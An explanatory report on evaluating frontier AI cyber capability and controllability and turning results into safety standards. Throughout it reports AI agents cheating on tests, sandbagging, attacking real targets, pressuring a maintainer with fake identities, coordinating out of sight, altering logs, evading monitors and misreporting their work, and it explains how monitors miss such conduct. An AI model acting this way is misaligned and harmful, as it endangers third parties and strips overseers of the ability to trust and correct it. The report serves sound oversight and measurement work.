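Testers can stage a whole cyberattack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

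Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If the attempts are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. At a true rate of 6.7 per cent, the model would have a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more successes, and at 65 per cent it would have about the same chance of three or fewer.

A standard may treat the model as able to take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has access, since it did so three times. The exact success rate hardly matters for an attacker who can keep trying, because even at 7 per cent, ten attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success. But AISI's range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert a security team, so the results don't give a success rate against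 a well-defended company.

It is harder to show that a model is below a threshold. Suppose a standard requires stricter safeguards unless the success rate on this range is below 50 per cent. Three successes in ten would not be enough to show that the model is below the threshold, because the interval reaches 65 per cent. Thirty in 100 would be enough, because the interval would be about 21 to 40 per cent.

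That interval accounts for chance but not for weak elicitation. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. If better elicitation could add 15 percentage points, the trigger should be 35 per cent instead of 50, and 30 successes in 100 attempts would no longer be enough to clear the model. A stricter trigger would require many more attempts. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model succeeds less than once in 100 attempts.

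AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. A small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate of a long attack. If a model has the same chance q of completing each step, it completes all 32 with probability q³². Raising q from 0.963 to 0.984 then doubles the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

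AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) described a network with stronger security and no planted way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started without a password and had to obtain an administrator's credentials. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

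A failed test does not establish an upper limit on what a model can do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in tests run around the model's release in September. Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a network that AISI also considered hardened. The two organisations used different targets, so both findings can be correct.

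AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because a larger budget or a human assistant might improve the results. It would be wrong to treat the results as a minimum success rate against a real company with a security team, because nobody responded to alarms on the range, AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

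### How long a task a model can complete

Some risks depend on whether a model can work alone on long projects, for example to speed up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. A ten-hour horizon means the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes an expert ten hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

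In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

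| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

All three methods have problems. Counting every cheat as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for long projects it never did. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR considers none of the figures robust.

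The model would pass a standard with a 24-hour limit on METR's usual estimate but fail it on the other two. The standard therefore has to specify, before anyone sees the results, how to score cheating. It could also require testers to report cheating separately, since the skill of finding bugs in a test environment is also useful for breaking into other software.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. In September, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks over ten working days to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research.

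In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

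In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do at work, because test designers favour tasks that a computer can score, while real projects are messier. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that indicate much shorter horizons. A test score can still be a lower bound on what a model can do, but only for the tasks in the test. Similarly, Hong and colleagues argue that good scores on written biology questions may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

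### Saturation and awareness of being tested

A test is saturated when models score close to the maximum. It still shows that they have the tested skill, but not how much further their abilities go or which model is more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws. According to noze's commentary on the release, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have scored higher on the original test because it had seen some of the older flaws during training.

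Saturation matters most to developers who want to show that a model is safe because it lacks a capability. They can use a test that is easier than causing the real harm. If the model can't take over a weakly defended practice network, it almost certainly can't take over a bank's. Once the model passes, this argument no longer works, and they need a harder test or evidence about safeguards. Harder tests are slow to make. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

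A model may also recognise that it is in a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The score is still a lower bound on what the model can do, but it could be far too low. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the model could underperform every time.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning and judged that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning is reliable only if the written reasoning accurately shows how the model reached its answers. By June 2026, METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to conceal misbehaviour.

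More realistic tests may be harder for a model to recognise, but they can also be dangerous. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. In one evaluation, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access that followed. These controls may lower scores if they remove tools that an attacker would have.

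### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measurement of a model's capability would not show how often people will try to misuse it, whether safeguards will stop them or how much damage misuse would do. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation, argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a catastrophe. That may be because few people tried, because safeguards worked or because serious attackers needed more time, and a few months without a catastrophe are not enough to determine which.

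Results also depend on the target. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

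Suppose a model succeeds against 90 per cent of poorly maintained networks and 5 per cent of well-maintained ones. If 60 per cent of potential targets are poorly maintained, p is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56. If half of the poorly maintained targets become well maintained, p falls to about 0.31, although the model and its test scores have not changed.

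## Measuring whether a system can be controlled

In the formula for residual risk, c is the chance that control stops an episode that the system could otherwise complete. No single test can measure c, because control can fail in four ways. A system may go beyond what people authorised it to do. Its safeguards may fail when a user tries to misuse it. It may do something harmful that nobody notices. Or people may notice but be unable to stop it or repair the damage.

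A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Larkfield's agent might almost never leave its authorised scope on its own, yet help any criminal who words a request cleverly. A controllability standard therefore needs separate evidence on scope, misuse, visibility and stopping.

### Staying within the authorised scope

Someone first has to write down the agent's scope, including which machines, accounts and data it may use, whom it may contact and how much it may spend. Testers can then give the agent tasks in which exceeding that scope would help, and count how often it does so. They can also replay real past tasks or review records of what agents did at work.

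Several such tests appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release:

| Share of runs in which the model: | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
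| Seriously overstepped in replays of staff coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than its predecessor on every test, but its rate of overstepping ranges from zero to 19 per cent depending on the test, so any limit on overstepping has to specify which test it applies to. OpenAI designed most of the tests to tempt a model into overstepping. Only the replays use ordinary work. They draw on 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, but another AI model simulated the tools. In one of the 34 serious cases, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it used a service's secret key to read workplace messages without asking.

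The wording of the instructions matters too. According to OpenAI, AISI simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer should get credit for the lower rate only if its product always includes such an instruction, since customers often leave the limits unstated.

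If a model passes, testers know only that one version, with particular tools and instructions, rarely oversteps its limits in tasks like the ones they tested. The model may still be able to overstep them, so the developer also needs barriers that stop it if it tries.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Some of the best evidence about scope comes from evaluations that went wrong. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

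AISI had turned on internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking requests. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. But other agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points out that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they ran. The incident is therefore evidence of how models behave when the limits are unstated, not of weak sandboxes. It also doesn't show how often this would happen with ordinary customers, who get the models with the filters on.

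OpenAI had a larger incident earlier that month, while testing agents on another set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the exercises were scored, so that they could cheat.

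The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their tasks. Clearer instructions might therefore have helped less than they did in AISI's simulation. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat, because its agreed scope did not cover how well the safeguards worked. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

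### Holding up against misuse

Testers measure safeguards against misuse by attacking them. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to give help it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. A useful test report states who the attackers were, how long they had, what they knew about the safeguards and how many tries they needed.

Testers must also send harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would stop all misuse. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 for handling the most severe requests safely, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored lower for answering harmless requests, at 0.978 against Sol's 0.989.

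How well a safeguard works also depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 7 per cent in 15 attempts and 92 per cent in 500. A developer that bans attackers after a few attempts is therefore much safer than one with the same filter and no bans. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0 per cent for Sol.

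Most products have several layers of safeguards. If a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and a separate filter stops 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent get through. But if the filter misses the same requests as the model, 10 per cent get through. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its filters so that they are less likely to fail together. To find out whether this works, testers have to attack the complete product.

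Outside evaluators can't always test the final version of a system's safeguards. Before the release of GPT-5.5, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem and cited its own tests, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. If AISI had tested it and found no jailbreak, that would have shown only that one team could not break that configuration in the time it had, but it would still have been better evidence than OpenAI's own claim.

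### Seeing what the system is doing

A monitor is often a second AI model that checks the first model's work and alerts staff to anything suspicious. It can read that model's actions, such as commands and messages, and its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. To test a monitor, evaluators have a model misbehave in some runs. They count how many of those runs the monitor catches and how many harmless runs it flags by mistake.

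False alarms can make a good monitor much less useful. Suppose that Larkfield's agent does 100,000 tasks a month and oversteps in 60 of them. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest produces 57 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If staff have time to check only a tenth of the alerts, picked at random, they will find about six of the 60 cases.

A developer can rank alerts by urgency, but then the ranking needs testing too. At OpenAI, only top-ranked alerts page the security team. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes avoided triggering a top-ranked alert.

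OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought tend to be shorter and more often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The model is also better at following instructions about how to write them. With chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. OpenAI calls this ability "CoT controllability", a confusing name because a model that has more of it is harder for people to control.

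Astra can do some work without writing out any reasoning that can be read. In AISI's tests, reported by OpenAI, its time horizon on maths problems was 30.9 minutes when it had to answer without a chain of thought, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

How much a monitor misses depends on the kind of misbehaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal this, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. An attack leaves traces in the commands, while a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. Monitoring is therefore much better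 evidence that a model isn't doing something destructive than that it tried its best in a capability test. These experiments measured what Astra can hide when told to, not how often it would hide things unprompted.

The records may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The researchers saw only small alterations but could not rule out others. A developer that relies on logs needs to keep them where the system can't change them, and an auditor has to check that the developer has done so.

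Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers of the network repeatedly. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that Astra's architecture did not cause its greater control over its chain of thought. The company has also promised not to let monitoring degrade beyond an unstated limit unless it has new ways to show that models behave well. A standard could set such a limit by requiring monitors to catch a minimum share of a fixed set of planted misbehaviour without exceeding a maximum rate of false alarms. The developer of a system that met this standard could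 monitor it for those kinds of misbehaviour, though perhaps not for new ones.

### Stopping a system and repairing the damage

The evidence on whether a system can be controlled is mostly how long people take to notice a problem, decide what to do, halt every copy and restore what the system changed. In AISI's incident, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour, according to AISI. Stopping the runs took less than 2 per cent of the total time. A faster off switch would therefore have made little difference, but live monitoring of the runs, which AISI is now introducing, could have saved days.

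Cleanup took longer. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident. Other incidents, such as data leaks, might be impossible to reverse.

An alert counts towards c only if someone acts on it in time. If a monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful episodes and staff stop 80 per cent of those before the harm occurs, c is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The monitor that OpenAI runs on customers' use of Astra can pause or end a conversation automatically. But it runs while the agent is working instead of approving each action first, so OpenAI accepts that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from other companies' software, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the work.

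Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after hundreds of them had joined the attack. A developer can't count a victim's defences as its own ability to stop a system, even if those defences reduce the harm.

### What a shutdown demonstration would prove

In late 2026, a panel of experts convened by California's governor recommended that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut down models in an emergency, according to CalMatters. The panel also wanted state officials to be able to order a shutdown.

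Suppose an inspector arrives at Larkfield unannounced on a Sunday night and asks for a full stop while the agent is working on 400 jobs. The engineer on duty gives the order, and 396 jobs stop within two minutes. The other four run for three more hours on a customer's servers that Larkfield can't reach directly. The drill proves that someone with the authority to stop the agent was available and that the command reached 99 per cent of the jobs, which is more than an announced drill on a weekday morning would have proved. It also reveals a gap that Larkfield can fix.

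Because the inspector started the drill, it does not show that Larkfield would have noticed a real emergency, or that managers would order a shutdown that angers every customer. Past pauses are some evidence of willingness. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of research workloads paused until they met new security requirements. But a planned pause of internal work is easier than switching off a product within minutes.

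The command also reaches only the copies that the developer knows about and controls, so it wouldn't stop copies run from stolen or published weights. A system that stops in a drill might still resist in the middle of a task, or might have stopped only because it recognised the drill. Testers could look for resistance by giving the system a goal that it can't reach if it stops, then sending the command without warning.

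An agent's actions can have effects after it stops running. In AISI's incident, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In OpenAI's incident, according to Wijk and colleagues, agents set up programs that sent information to the other agents after their own runs had ended. A thorough demonstration would therefore include searching for anything left running and timing a restoration from backups.

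### How many clean trials are enough

Serious control failures may be so rare that a test finds none. Suppose that the true failure rate is f and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of f for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. So a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7. A tester who sees one failure in 3,000 trials can therefore claim only a rate below about 0.16 per cent, and would need about 4,700 trials with only one failure to claim 0.1 per cent.

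In replays of 54,218 of OpenAI's coding tasks, the monitor flagged nothing at the highest severity, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about one such case in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would have recognised every case. If it recognises only one in ten, the bound rises to about one in 1,800.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research task. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The rule of three puts the rate with the explanation below 0.015 per cent, less than a tenth of the 0.17 per cent observed without it. Trials without falsification, however many there are, support a claim only about the conditions tested.

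Whether 0.1 per cent is low enough depends on how the system is used. If Larkfield's agent does a million tasks a year, that rate allows 1,000 failures a year. To support a claim of less than one failure a year, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. They can't run enough trials to show that a catastrophe would happen less than once a century, so a developer also has to give reasons to expect its barriers to hold, for example in a safety case.

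### Why the trials are rarely independent or representative

Testers often reach a large n by repeating a few scenarios. Each repeat uses the same model and the same situation, so it adds less information than a new scenario would. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here, m is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent runs, and if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The correction is rough for very rare failures, but it shows why a standard should set a minimum number of scenarios as well as runs.

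Agents can also influence one another, a risk that tests of each agent alone can't measure. If 1,200 isolated agents each had a 1 per cent chance of joining an attack, one would expect 12 to join. In July about 700 did, after they had found a way to communicate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues counted only those that used the message board, so the failure rate was not 700 in 1,200. The attack was a single event with many participants. Similarly, most of the 19 actions in AISI's incident belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

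Trials are unrepresentative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in its chain of thought in 50.6 per cent of Apollo Research's samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists another developer's model, Meta's Muse Spark, as having the highest rate of such awareness Apollo had observed by May 2026.

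Replaying real work makes models less likely to recognise a test, but some still do. In OpenAI's replays, 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs showed awareness of a test, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original work. When OpenAI excluded runs in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This comparison is more reliable than either model's absolute rate because both models faced the same tasks and the same monitor. It could still mislead if Astra recognises tests without writing so more often than Sol does.

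Misuse tests are also difficult because attackers don't choose their requests at random. They look for requests that work and share them. If a safeguard fails on only one request in 100,000 and that request becomes public, attackers can use it to get past the safeguard every time.

Incidents outside staged tests avoid some of this artificiality, but they rarely show how often a model misbehaves. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Without the total number of runs, nobody can tell whether such cases are common. METR also wants to know whether training suppresses evidence of worse misbehaviour. If a developer trains its model against every failure it finds, the count may fall because the model has improved, or because only the failures the monitor can recognise have disappeared.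 To distinguish between these explanations, an assessor needs to know which failures the developer trained against and to test the model for others.

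## Turning a risk assessment into a standard

A risk estimate becomes a requirement once someone decides what level of risk is acceptable and what a developer must do when a system exceeds that level. Many developers publish these decisions in a safety framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and a company piloted the first framework that September.

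### From an estimate to a rule

Larkfield's acceptance criterion was 0.5 serious break-ins a year. That number is a judgement about how much harm people should accept in return for the agent's benefits, and no test could have produced it. A government therefore has at least as good a claim to set it as Larkfield's engineers do.

The standard then needs tiers that testers can tell apart, for example by how often the agent takes over a practice network. Each tier requires a level of control, which follows from the formula for residual risk. If L is the highest acceptable number of break-ins a year, then:

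1 − c ≤ L / (N × p)

Larkfield expects 80 attempts a year (N). Suppose that the practice network is about as hard to break into as real targets. The standard takes p from the top of each tier, because every system in the tier has to stay within the limit:

| Tier | Agent's success rate | Share that safeguards must stop | Share with a safety margin of two | Clean trials needed to show the last share |
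|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5% | 87.5% | 93.8% | About 50 |
| 2 | 5 to 20% | 96.9% | 98.4% | About 190 |
| 3 | 20 to 50% | 98.8% | 99.4% | About 480 |

The shares are out of the attempts that the agent could otherwise complete. The margin halves the limit to 0.25 break-ins a year in case the estimates are wrong. The last column is calculated with the rule of three, assuming independent trials.

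Larkfield's agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time and its safeguards stop 90 per cent of those attempts. That is enough for tier 1 only without the margin, so the standard also has to state what happens when an agent falls short. Larkfield might have to withhold the agent, sell it to fewer customers or withdraw it until better safeguards pass the trials. An agent that succeeds more than half the time would stay off the market until someone had written requirements for a fourth tier.

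*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules as if-then pairs. If a measure of danger reaches one threshold, a measure of control must reach another, or the developer must pause. The paper recommends that developers choose both thresholds in advance and explain why the pair keeps the remaining risk acceptable.

### One agent under three forms of rule

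Suppose Larkfield trains a new version that succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts. With 80 attempts a year and safeguards that stop 90 per cent, the estimate rises from 0.4 to 1.6 break-ins a year.

Under a capability threshold, a regulator might require a filter, round-the-clock monitoring and identity checks for any agent that succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time. Larkfield has all three, now that its monitoring team works weekends, so it can sell the new version. An inspector can check this quickly. But the rule allows four times as many break-ins as before, and it would allow still more if the number of customers grew.

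A limit on residual risk would stop the sale, since 1.6 is above the limit of 0.5. To meet the limit, Larkfield could choose the cheaper of two options, either improving its safeguards until they stopped about 97 per cent of workable attempts or accepting so few customers that attempts fell to 25 a year. It could also claim that there would be only 25 attempts in the first place, which an inspector would find hard to disprove because nobody has bought the product yet.

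The regulator could instead demand a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of other safety-critical technology have long used safety cases. According to Stelling and colleagues, the argument for frontier AI usually takes one of three forms: the model lacks the dangerous capability, its safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the capability, or it is unlikely to attempt the harm.

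Larkfield can't argue that its agent lacks the capability. It has to show that the filter, the monitoring and the identity checks would stop nearly every criminal, and a reviewer can challenge each step. The reviewer might ask whether criminals who know how to beat the filter also know how to look like ordinary customers, or whether they steal accounts from people who have passed the identity check. Neither the list of safeguards nor the formula would prompt these questions. But a good review takes skill and time, and two reviewers may disagree. The case still needs an acceptance criterion, because "acceptably safe" could mean one break-in a year or a hundred.

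### The EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses capability tiers and requires a justification of the result. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

For each major risk, a company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may also base them on the model's tendencies or on estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.

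It must then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin has to cover possible improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. These errors compound when they occur together. If new tools raised the success rate of Larkfield's original agent from 5 to 8 per cent, and its safeguards turned out to stop 85 per cent of workable attempts instead of 90, the estimate would rise from 0.4 break-ins a year to 0.96, which is more than a twofold margin would cover.

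A company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting, withholding or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of its decision, including the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. For Larkfield, one such condition might be a public jailbreak that gets past its filter. The company also has to compare the risk with and without safeguards, which lets the AI Office see how much of the safety claim depends on them.

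The Code sets no common limit on risk. Each company sets its own limit and may express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate". The margin only has to be "appropriate". Larkfield could choose a limit of 0.5 break-ins a year or 50, but it would have to defend its choice to a regulator that can now investigate and fine it. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act.

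### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI relies mainly on capability thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas that the company tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI prioritizes capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

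OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each area. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

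The acceptance criterion, "sufficiently minimized", is hard to check. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. Two assessors could agree on how risky a model is and still disagree about whether OpenAI may release it, if one would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of severe harm and the other only one in a million.

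The framework led to action in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that this added 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. It also applied the new security requirements to other cyber-related work. A possible Critical rating was therefore enough to trigger substantial safeguards before release. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened a month earlier, and nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have done because of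 the threshold alone.

The levels measure danger but not control. The 2025 version listed deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards only as "research categories", which OpenAI was still learning to evaluate. Yet OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor control. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the reasons. The model was less truthful than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A standard could turn that decision into a rule by setting a maximum rate for each fault.

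### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, eight days after a model in training had found a way around the company's block on internet access. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but it acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

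The guidelines cover how to train, contain and monitor a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should block progress if the model recognises tests too often. They should use versions of the model from the training run to attack its sandbox, and store records where agents can't alter them. An urgent alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

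Most of these are named safeguards, so the guidelines are closer to a checklist than to an argument. A safety case would also have to explain why these measures together are enough for a particular model. If it relies on a monitor with "high recall", meaning one that catches most misbehaviour, the developer has to state how much the monitor catches and how much harm the misbehaviour it misses could do.

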